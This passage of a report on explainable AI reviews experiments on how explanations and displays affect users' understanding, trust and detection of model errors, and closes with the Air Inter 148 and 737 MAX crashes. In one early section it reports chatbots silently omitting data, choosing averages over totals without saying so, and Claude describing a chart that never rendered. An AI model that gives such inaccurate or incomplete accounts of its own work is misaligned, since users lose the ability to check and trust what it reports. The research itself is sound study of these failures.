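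The deception can be unintentional. A cautious designer might remove race from an explanation because it looks inflammatory, or an algorithm might drop it because postcode predicts the model's outputs almost as well. A full list of the model's inputs would partly guard against this, because the judge could see that the model used race, though not how much weight it had.

### Choices hidden in a chart

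A display can mislead even when every number on it is correct. In *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), 20 people with no training in data visualisation made charts with ChatGPT in 60 sessions. Two of them asked for trends in film budgets and earnings and got line charts with almost identical designs but opposite trends. ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average in one and the yearly total in the other, and told neither person which it had used.

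Film budgets can fall on average while rising in total. Suppose studios release 10 films in one year with budgets of $50 million each, and 20 films the next year with budgets of $30 million each. The average falls from $50 million to $30 million, while the total rises from $500 million to $600 million. An investor who wants to know what a typical film costs needs the average, and one who wants to know the size of the industry needs the total.

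The researchers then gave the opening requests from all 60 sessions to two other chatbots, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude often left out data without saying so, including genres with very few films, cars listed with zero horsepower and a year with only five entries. Some of these omissions may have been sensible, since a car with zero horsepower is probably a recording error, but the user should know what is missing. Gemini justified its choices more often than the others, but it also excluded some genres without giving a reason.

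Users are unlikely to discover such choices. Across the 60 ChatGPT sessions, Lee and colleagues counted only three attempts to check the data or the method. They recommend disclosure at the point of use, which means stating each important choice beside the part of the chart or text it affects. The label on the vertical axis could read "average budget per film", and a note under the chart could list the omitted years. If a help page only stated that the system "may aggregate data", the investor would not know which trend she was looking at.

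The same principle applies to a risk score. The words "uses a blood test from Tuesday" belong next to the 40%, where the doctor will see them as she decides.

Lee and colleagues warn that disclosing everything could overwhelm beginners, so they would show the choices that materially change the chart up front and let users expand the rest. Software could use value of information to identify which choices to show up front. For example, it could draw the chart once with the average and once with the total, and if the trend reverses, put the choice in the title. If both versions lead to the same conclusion, the choice can go in a note. Nobody has yet tested whether this kind of disclosure improves people's decisions, and the people who missed an instruction in an on-screen explanation might miss a label too.

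An interface can make the choices harder to overlook by asking users to approve them. *LegoUI* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a tool that designs web pages. Before drawing anything, the tool lists the assumptions it has inferred from the user's request, such as "the logo should use strong contrast", and the user can accept, reject or add to them. The 15 people who tested it reported more transparency and control than with tools that produce a finished page at once, but reviewing the list took extra effort, especially when an item was abstract. For a chart, it may be worth asking users to review two or three choices this way, but not thirty.

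The disclosure also has to be true. In some of Claude's responses, the chart failed to appear but the text still described a "strong downward slope" in it. A chatbot that can describe a missing chart could also report an average when its code had calculated a total. The software should therefore take the label from the code that processed the data, which records what was done, instead of having the language model write it from memory.

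## Whether users understand and trust a model more when they see more

A flag beside a score helps only users who understand what it means. Many designers also hope that users will trust a model more when they see more of it, but understanding a model is separate from trusting it. A nurse can learn exactly how a sepsis score works and decide not to trust it, or trust it completely without knowing how it works. There is fairly good evidence that seeing more of a model improves comprehension modestly. The evidence on trust is mixed, and designers shouldn't always aim to increase it.

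### An admissions algorithm shown in five ways

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared displays of an algorithm that sorted applicants to a graduate school into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. The algorithm was a linear model that added up 15 weighted facts about each applicant, such as test scores and grades. Most of the 199 people in the online experiment were not experts, and 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

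A control group saw only a list of the facts the algorithm considered. The other four groups saw applicants' profiles with the algorithm's decisions. Two of these groups could browse fixed profiles, and two could change a profile and watch the decision change. In each pair, one group also saw the algorithm's internal workings, shown as a bar chart of how the weighted facts added up to the decision.

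Everyone then answered 12 questions about what the algorithm would do. Someone who had learned nothing about the algorithm might still guess that better grades help an applicant, so the researchers hid the names of three facts and asked how changing each would affect the decision. The next table gives the averages implied by their statistical model.

| Display | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent | Reported understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
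|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Fixed profiles and workings | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable profiles and workings | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

Both interactivity and a bar chart of the model's workings improved comprehension. Cheng and colleagues report that interactivity added about two correct answers and the bar chart about one. However, their coefficients are consistent with each other only if they combined the control group with the people who saw plain fixed profiles, which makes both gains look larger. Comparing the four interfaces directly gives gains of about 1.6 correct answers for interactivity and 0.7 for the bar chart. Cheng and colleagues also write that all four interfaces beat the control group's list of facts, but their table shows no significant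 gain for plain fixed profiles.

Interactive interfaces took longer to use. With every interface, each extra correct answer came with roughly two extra minutes, so adjustable profiles may have helped partly because people spent longer on them. A nurse with a list of alerts doesn't have that time, although she might during training.

Even with the best display, people got fewer than two-thirds of the answers right, though the model was simple enough to draw as one bar. That is a problem for Rudin's view, because a display can contain the whole model without enabling users to predict what it will do. But fifteen facts is about twice as many as she thinks people can keep in mind, and people might have done better with a shorter model. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people were best at predicting the output of a model that was both small and visible.

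The bar chart improved people's answers but did not make them feel they understood the algorithm better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people saw from the chart how complicated the calculation was, or that reading it tired them enough to reduce their confidence. The chart would have appeared useless to a designer who asked people only whether they understood the algorithm.

### How complete and how accurate an explanation should be

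*Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) calls an explanation complete if it covers everything that affects the output, and sound if what it covers is accurate. Suppose a sepsis model is a neural network with twenty inputs. A screen that correctly names three of them is sound but incomplete. If the screen names all twenty but presents them as points to add up, when the network combines them in a more complicated way, the explanation is complete but less sound.

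Completeness mattered more than precision for the accuracy of people's mental models of how the system works. People also judged the more complete explanations more worth the effort of reading. This contradicts the intuition that busy users always want less. It also suggests that when a designer has to simplify, approximating how an input works is usually better than removing it from the screen. With the sepsis model that counted antibiotic orders, for example, a nurse would have learned more from a crude mention of antibiotics than from a precise account of everything else.

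Kulesza's group has also advised designers not to overwhelm the user, which limits how complete an explanation can be. Text length is only a rough guide to that limit. Lage and colleagues (2019) asked people to work out the output of a rule-based model, check a proposed output and predict the effect of changing an input. Newly defined concepts slowed people down more than repeated terms did. For example, a set of rules might define "unstable" as a fast pulse with low blood pressure and then use the word in three places. This shortens the rules, but the reader has to remember the definition. Spelling out both conditions each time takes more space but may be quicker to read.

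An earlier paper on the same problem, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), argued that researchers had proposed many kinds of explanation, including trees and rule lists, with little guidance on when each was appropriate. Task difficulty is one factor in that choice. *Benefits and Trade-Offs of Different Model Representations in Decision Support Systems* compared three displays for people without expertise. An intuitive display worked well for easy and medium tasks, but people did best on hard tasks with a richer, more visually demanding one.

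### What people read into an easy explanation

Tests of comprehension usually ask about what an explanation contains. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, also asked about what it leaves out. They showed 200 people in Britain four kinds of explanation for models that sorted patients into high or low risk of a chronic disease:

- a bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall
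- a map of how the prediction for one patient would change with two inputs, such as weight and blood sugar
- a counterfactual, which is a sentence giving the smallest change that would have altered the result
- the whole model, as a decision tree or as an equation with a table of weights

The models were simple enough for every explanation to be perfectly faithful, so any misunderstanding came from the reader. For each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. The importance chart, for instance, shows that a model relies heavily on insulin and body mass index, but not whether higher values raise or lower the predicted risk. The correct response to a statement that higher values raise the risk was therefore "cannot infer".

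| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Recognised what it did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two inputs | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the coefficients in the paper's statistical model. Random guessing among the three responses would be right a third of the time, and people did worse than that on three of the four explanations. The map and the chart were the easiest to understand, and people also rated them the easiest, but they led to the most unfounded conclusions. People recognised the limits of the counterfactual significantly more often than those of the other three, but the gaps between the whole model and the map and chart could be due to chance.

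People who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who saw that they could not draw one. This difference was significant for the importance chart and the whole model, but not for the other two. People who scored high on questions about what the explanations did show were about as likely as low scorers to infer something the explanations did not show.

These mistakes may have been sensible guesses, based on the common knowledge that a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. But a model can learn something that contradicts common sense, as the pneumonia model did with asthma. A doctor who saw asthma on an importance chart for that model might feel reassured, assuming that asthma raised the predicted risk when it actually lowered it.

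Psychologists call a related mistake the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something far better than they do. They may feel sure they know how a zip works until somebody asks them to describe it step by step. With a model, the illusion can begin when an explanation answers one question clearly. Users find the explanation easy to follow, assume they therefore understand the model, and fill the gaps with what they already believe. Nothing on the screen contradicts them, because the explanation is accurate but incomplete.

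Stating the limits beside the explanation would help, as Xuan and colleagues suggest, though they did not test such warnings. A line under the importance chart could read "does not show whether a high value raises or lowers the risk". A quiz would also break the illusion, because a nurse who has to predict three of the model's outputs during training will find out which ones she gets wrong.

In a series of experiments, Schaffer's *A Quantitative Investigation into the Design Trade-offs in Decision Support Systems* found that explanations and controls made people trust a complex algorithm more, follow it more and feel more satisfied with it. They also led people to form incorrect beliefs about the data.

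### When more detail raises trust and when it lowers it

Trust did not change in the admissions experiment, even among people who had learned how the algorithm worked. Their written comments suggest why. Some thought an algorithm would miss exceptional cases, and others wanted to plead their case to a person. One found the algorithm reliable but added, "I am still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision." A better chart would not remove that objection. The objection would matter less in decision support, where a person decides, so the result may not apply to a hospital. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a change of up to half a point on the seven-point scale.

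The effect of an explanation can depend on whether people like the result. René Kizilcec took a class whose professor used an algorithm to correct for strict and lenient markers. It raised the grades of students whose teaching assistant marked below the average. According to an article on The Living Library, the professor answered complaints by emailing the class a full explanation of the method, and more complaints arrived, some of them angrier.

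In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested three levels of explanation in an online course. Students submitted essays, their classmates marked them, and an algorithm adjusted the marks. WARC, a marketing information service, gives the number of students as 103. The middle level included a paragraph about how the grading worked. The fullest level also showed the classmates' raw marks and how the algorithm had changed each one to reach the final grade.

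Students who got about the grade they expected trusted the process equally, however much explanation they saw. Those who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less if they saw the least explanation. A paragraph explaining the procedure removed that loss of trust, but showing the raw marks brought it back. This may be because a general account of a fair procedure gives a disappointed student little to dispute, while a list of marks lets her see that two classmates gave her 85 and the algorithm reduced it. Similarly, in Springer and Whittaker's emotion-rating studies, explanations raised people's opinion of the tool only when its rating had surprised them.

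Kizilcec concludes that an interface should be neither too opaque nor too transparent. That follows if the aim is to keep students' trust, but the experiment measured their attitudes and did not test whether their grades were fair. Some of the students who calmed down after reading the paragraph may have had good reason to complain, and the raw marks would have helped them do so.

Showing more detail lowered trust in other settings too. Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner (2020) varied what people saw of a tool that helped them classify texts, and found that transparency could reduce trust. In the experiment by Katzburg and colleagues, the 47 critical care physicians reported less trust when they saw the features behind a prediction.

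In that experiment, one group of physicians saw a table of the ten inputs that mattered most to the algorithm, many of them measurements that clinicians seldom use. The other groups saw the measurements that clinicians normally check, with the healthy range for each. Every group also saw charts of how ten relevant measurements had changed over time. The experiment therefore varied how familiar the information was, rather than how much of it the physicians saw. The first group rated the algorithm's technical competence lower than the others did, but not its reliability or how well they could understand it. They may have doubted the algorithm because it seemed to rely on the wrong measurements.

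### Why lower trust can be the better result

A sepsis model might work well in the emergency department and badly in intensive care. Suppose nurses see only the score and rate their trust in it at 5 out of 7 in both units. The hospital then tries two new displays, and average trust falls to 4 with each.

| Display | Trust in the emergency department | Trust in intensive care | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
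| Score only | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Display A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Display B | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The nurses have learned from Display A where the model works, but Display B has left them suspicious of it everywhere. A questionnaire that measures only overall trust in the system can't distinguish the two displays, and both would look worse than the score alone. To find out whether trust is better calibrated, researchers have to measure it separately where the model is reliable and where it is not. None of the trust results for the admissions algorithm, the peer-graded essays or the physicians are separated in this way.

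The physicians' lower trust was probably no improvement, because every prediction they saw was accurate. It may not have affected patients, since the physicians still agreed with the system about as often as the others did. Lower trust was justified, however, for the biased bail model that Lakkaraju and Bastani built. People trusted that model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed its use of race and gender, so anyone who chose between the explanations by their trust ratings would have chosen the misleading ones.

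### Why people's preferences do not predict their decisions

Researchers often test explanations by asking people which they prefer or having them predict a model's output, because both are cheaper than studying real decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such results hold for real decisions. People saw pictures of 24 plates of food, and a simulated system, which was right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each one.

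The system gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four other plates that the system classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the system's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the system's recommendation and an explanation. Each of the 65 used both kinds of explanation, one after the other.

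| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the system: trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the system: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding for themselves: trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding for themselves: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding for themselves: correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding for themselves: correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

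People preferred the similar plates in the prediction test, but people making decisions preferred the ingredient list. A designer who ran only the prediction test would have chosen the plates and expected users to like them. When the system was wrong, people making decisions were right 15 percentage points less often with the list than with the plates. This difference did not show up in average accuracy, because the system was usually right, or in people's preferences. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and found the same main results.

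In this study, having either kind of explanation raised trust from 3.17 to 3.56 and accuracy from 68% to 74%. Only 19 people received recommendations without explanations, so these figures are less certain than the comparison between the two kinds of explanation. They still show that the admissions experiment's finding of no effect on trust does not always hold.

The researchers think the prediction task misleads because people can't do it without studying the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skim or ignore it. They found some support for this when 11 people did the decision task in person while describing their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay the kind of attention that the prediction task requires. If so, a hospital that tests a prototype in the common way, by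 having a few nurses talk their way through it, could be wrong about which screen they will like on the ward.

The same doubt applies to the quizzes about the admissions algorithm and the disease models. In both cases, researchers told people to study an explanation and then tested them on it, so the scores measure what people can learn from a display, which is probably more than a busy user will take in.

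Users' confidence, like their preference, is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a study of matching conference papers with suitable reviewers, in which the software highlighted passages to explain its suggestions. The highlights made participants more confident, and most believed the highlights had helped, but their decisions were significantly worse. The participants were standing in for real conference organisers, who know the field and might have noticed irrelevant highlights.

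Some evidence supports asking people about a system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) combined questions about how transparent, usable and predictable a system seemed into one scale, and found that the scores correlated with both performance and trust. The researchers derived the scale from their own results after the experiment, so it needs testing on new data. People may answer a question about predictability, such as "could you predict what this system will do?", more accurately than a question about which screen they prefer, because it makes them consider what they know.

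Users who find a system clear may do better with it than users who find it confusing, even if everyone does worse with the display that most of them prefer. A hospital choosing between two displays therefore has to compare the decisions that nurses make with each. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* similarly says that researchers should name the task that a new kind of explanation will improve and describe how they expect people to use it. For nurses, the task might be deciding which patients to phone the physician about, and the test would have to include patients whose scores are wrong.

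## Whether users catch more errors when they see more

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a similar test with apartments instead of patients. In four experiments, 3,800 people in the United States estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, most of them with help from a model. For a few apartments, the model's prediction was far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the model's workings stayed closer to those predictions than people who saw only the predictions, the opposite of what we would expect if seeing the workings helped users catch errors.

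### One model on four screens

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area. One version of the linear regression model used only bathrooms and floor area, and the other used all eight facts. The researchers showed each version with its coefficients (the amounts it added or subtracted for each fact) either visible or hidden, which made four screens. With one exception, they chose apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000, so differences in people's answers came from the display.

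The two-feature version was:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model works reasonably well for ordinary apartments, but it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. One apartment was invented to exploit this weakness, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 came from the two extra bathrooms. A second unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. This was the exception for which the two versions of the model disagreed.

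In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more, with the unusual ones last. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. A fifth group had no model.

People who could see the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. The researchers expected them to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments too, which would have improved their price estimates because the model was more accurate than they were. But they followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. People who saw all eight coefficients were worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed them least closely and estimated prices least accurately, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results.

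On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients corrected the inflated price less than people who did not. On the two-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients were not significantly closer to the model's price, but their estimates were further from the real price. Having any model made people less accurate on this apartment than having none.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused the first group. The main results were the same.

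### A first estimate and a warning

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, visible coefficients made no significant difference on either unusual apartment. The weight people gave to the advice also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. A group told that the predictions came from a human expert followed them about as closely as people followed the hidden model.

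This kind of cognitive forcing may not keep people's first answers independent of the model. In a pilot for this experiment, people gave their first estimate for each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction. Those who could see the two-feature model gave first estimates closer to its predictions, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. A doctor who has used a points score for years may likewise apply it in her head, so her own answer could contain the same mistake as the score.

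The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, with 800 people who did not have to guess its predictions. It included the three-bathroom apartment and an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the people saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, with a request to take this into account.

| Experiment | People | Procedure | Effect of visible coefficients on the 726-square-foot, three-bathroom apartment |
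|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Guess the model's prediction, see it, estimate the price | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with lower prices | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | Estimate all the prices, then see the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | See the prediction, estimate the price | Less correction |
| 4, warning | 403 | The same, with a message about the layout | No significant difference |

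The warning made people correct the model's predictions more for both apartments. For the apartment in the table, it almost eliminated the difference between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't. For the smaller apartment, the remaining difference was not significant (p = 0.10), but the experiment can't rule out that some of it was real.

### Overload, anchoring or persuasion

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two reasons why seeing the coefficients did harm. The first is information overload, in which people busy with the coefficients overlook the odd layout. The second is anchoring, the tendency for estimates to drift towards a number already in view.

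In the first two experiments, people's guesses at the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. People who could see that each bathroom added $350,000 would guess high. Those who could not see this seem to have assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed lower. The first group therefore saw a higher number while estimating the price. In the third experiment, everyone saw an estimate made before the model appeared, so the display could not affect this number.

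In the fourth experiment, nobody guessed the model's prediction, yet visible coefficients still reduced people's corrections, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. The effect of the warning fits overload but does not prove it. The two-feature formula has only three numbers to take in. The coefficients may also have persuaded people, since "each bathroom is worth $350,000" sounds like a reason for a high price, and a warning about the layout would help with that too.

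The participants were online workers who received a flat fee regardless of accuracy. The experiments covered one neighbourhood and one kind of model, and the evidence on catching errors comes from three unusual apartments, two of them invented. An estate agent might have noticed a third bathroom regardless of how much of the model the interface showed.

The researchers themselves benefited from seeing the coefficients, which showed them that the model would overvalue bathrooms. A developer could find such a weakness the same way and write a warning that appears only for the cases it affects. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest using a second model to detect unusual cases, and hiding the original model's workings until users ask for them. The second model would miss errors in ordinary-looking cases. For example, many hospital patients receive antibiotics, so it might not flag a sepsis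 score that an antibiotic order had raised.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Experts might be better at catching errors, because they can recognise a bad reason. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

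Each clinician judged two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a saliency map, a heat map over the X-ray. Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

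| Model | Change in accuracy with the prediction alone | Change with the prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps gave clues to the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces a heat map for a patient who did not have pneumonia. It highlights areas outside the lungs because the model was responding to signs of age, such as low bone density. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Someone who sees a bright patch on a collarbone has to work out that the model is detecting age and that its prediction is therefore worthless.

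Jabbour and colleagues estimate that the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps could therefore have reversed more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. This is weak support for regulatory guidance that calls for explanations to protect against model errors.

Without heat maps, the standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, clinicians would be better off without the predictions if they were biased for more than about one patient in five.

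Experience partly protects users from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

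Heat maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The surgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, and the further rise to 88.5% with the heat maps was not significant.

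Some clinicians who agree with a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Other physicians, who could not see the suggestions, gave the same wrong diagnosis as the software in 19 of 47 consultations. The difference was not significant.

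### Explanations that make people agree

Explanations seem to do little to expose errors, yet many earlier experiments found them helpful. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that those experiments used models far more accurate than the participants. In one, people asked to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with a model that was right 87% of the time. In a task like this, anything that makes people follow the model more will improve their answers, even if they can't tell good advice from bad.

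Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model and unaided people were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the model's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a written argument for an answer to the logic question.

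On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the model was right 84%. People who saw the model's recommendations and confidence reached 89%. Explaining the recommended answer left accuracy about the same, at 88%. Explanations also produced no significant gain on the other two tasks.

These averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy by about five points when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and the researchers suggest that people learned to rely on the model less after seeing such clear errors.

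Bansal and colleagues also tried a display that explained the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a wrong answer improves accuracy only if the user can find the right one. Replacing the software's highlights with ones chosen by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either.

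In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with a system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the system concluded from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, people who saw them followed the combined advice more often, whether or not it was right. Seeing the conclusions disagree made no difference to people's decisions.

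The researchers made the system right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement between the two sources was no evidence that the advice was correct. Agreement often is evidence in ordinary life, so it was reasonable for participants to treat it that way. But before showing components separately, a designer should test whether their agreement predicts accuracy. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability.

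Showing a model's workings can also make people reject good advice. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024), participants ran a simulated bread shop and decided how many loaves to order. Those with little information about the ordering algorithm took its advice in 45% of rounds. The rate was 40% among those who saw its calculation step by step and 36% among those who also read about the reasons for its design, although only the second drop was clearly significant. Participants would have earned about 10% more by always following the algorithm. Altintas and colleagues think that seeing the calculation made participants believe they could do better.

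Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with either no help or one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help, and by 7.2 points compared with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation.

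Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses do not clearly support this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 25% to 31% of the time with the plain ones. GPT-4 was also correct slightly more often when it produced the steps (80% of diagnoses instead of 75%). An analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice still favoured the step-by-step explanations. Another, limited to cases where the advice was equally good or bad in every format, found no significant benefit.

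### Combining the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence levels did not significantly change these results.

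What did matter was whether the people or the AI system performed better alone. One of the studies used the same screens and an equally accurate AI system for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI system alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that users need skill at a task to tell when the system is wrong. On this account, people who knew birds could recognize the system's mistakes about them. People who were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews lacked the knowledge to do this, and their changes to the system's answers made the results worse. The hypothesis would also account for why explanations can't make up for a user's lack of skill at the task.

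A newer analysis found a different result on explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI system explained itself. This comparison has the weakness that Bansal and colleagues identified, which is that people can gain simply by following a strong system more often. The finding is also exploratory, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. In the experiments that also tested the AI system alone, people using the system still did worse on average than either people or the system alone, whichever did better.

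### Air Inter 148

In all these experiments, people knew a system was advising them and could see its advice. In two well-known aviation cases, pilots lacked equally basic information about what their aircraft was doing.

On 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320, hit a ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile as it approached Strasbourg. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the French commission of inquiry, the aircraft had been descending at about 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800.

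The pilots set the descent on a control panel with two modes. In one mode the number they entered was an angle, and in the other it was a rate of descent, but both appeared in the same window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as −3.3, and a rate of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as −33, without the last two zeros. The approach called for 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet a minute, so the correct rate was roughly:

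14,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 820 feet a minute

A pilot who entered "33" in the wrong mode would therefore have commanded a descent four times too fast.

The commission could not establish that this happened. It considered it fairly probable that the crew had confused the modes or entered a wrong value, and very unlikely that the panel was faulty. The cockpit also displayed the active mode, and other instruments showed the steep descent, but the crew did not notice. The contributing factors the commission listed included poor cross-checking between the pilots, the absence of a ground proximity warning system, and the design of the controls. Airbus later changed the window to show all four digits of a descent rate.

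### The 737 MAX

Boeing's manuals and training for 737 MAX pilots gave no description of an entire function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS used only one sensor at a time. When that sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS automatically lowered it by adjusting the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the lack of guidance about MCAS made it harder for crews to respond properly. Other contributing factors included reliance on one sensor, mistakes in that sensor's repair and installation,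 and a missing alert that should have warned the crew that the two sensors disagreed.

A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing had withheld the simulator result from the regulator, airlines and pilots.

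Telling pilots about MCAS would not have been enough to make the aircraft safe. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault on the same aircraft. They had never heard of MCAS, but they switched off the electric trim (the motor that moves the stabiliser) and landed safely. After the crash, Boeing and the regulator sent airlines instructions for handling the fault. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also switched off the electric trim, but according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, they could not then adjust the stabiliser by hand. The flight data show the electric trim working again shortly afterwards. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

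### Why hiding a state differs from hiding a coefficient

People still had enough information to doubt the prediction when the researchers hid the coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom, which was one step in the calculation. They could see the predicted price and the apartment's unusual number of bathrooms, and they knew that the price came from a model.

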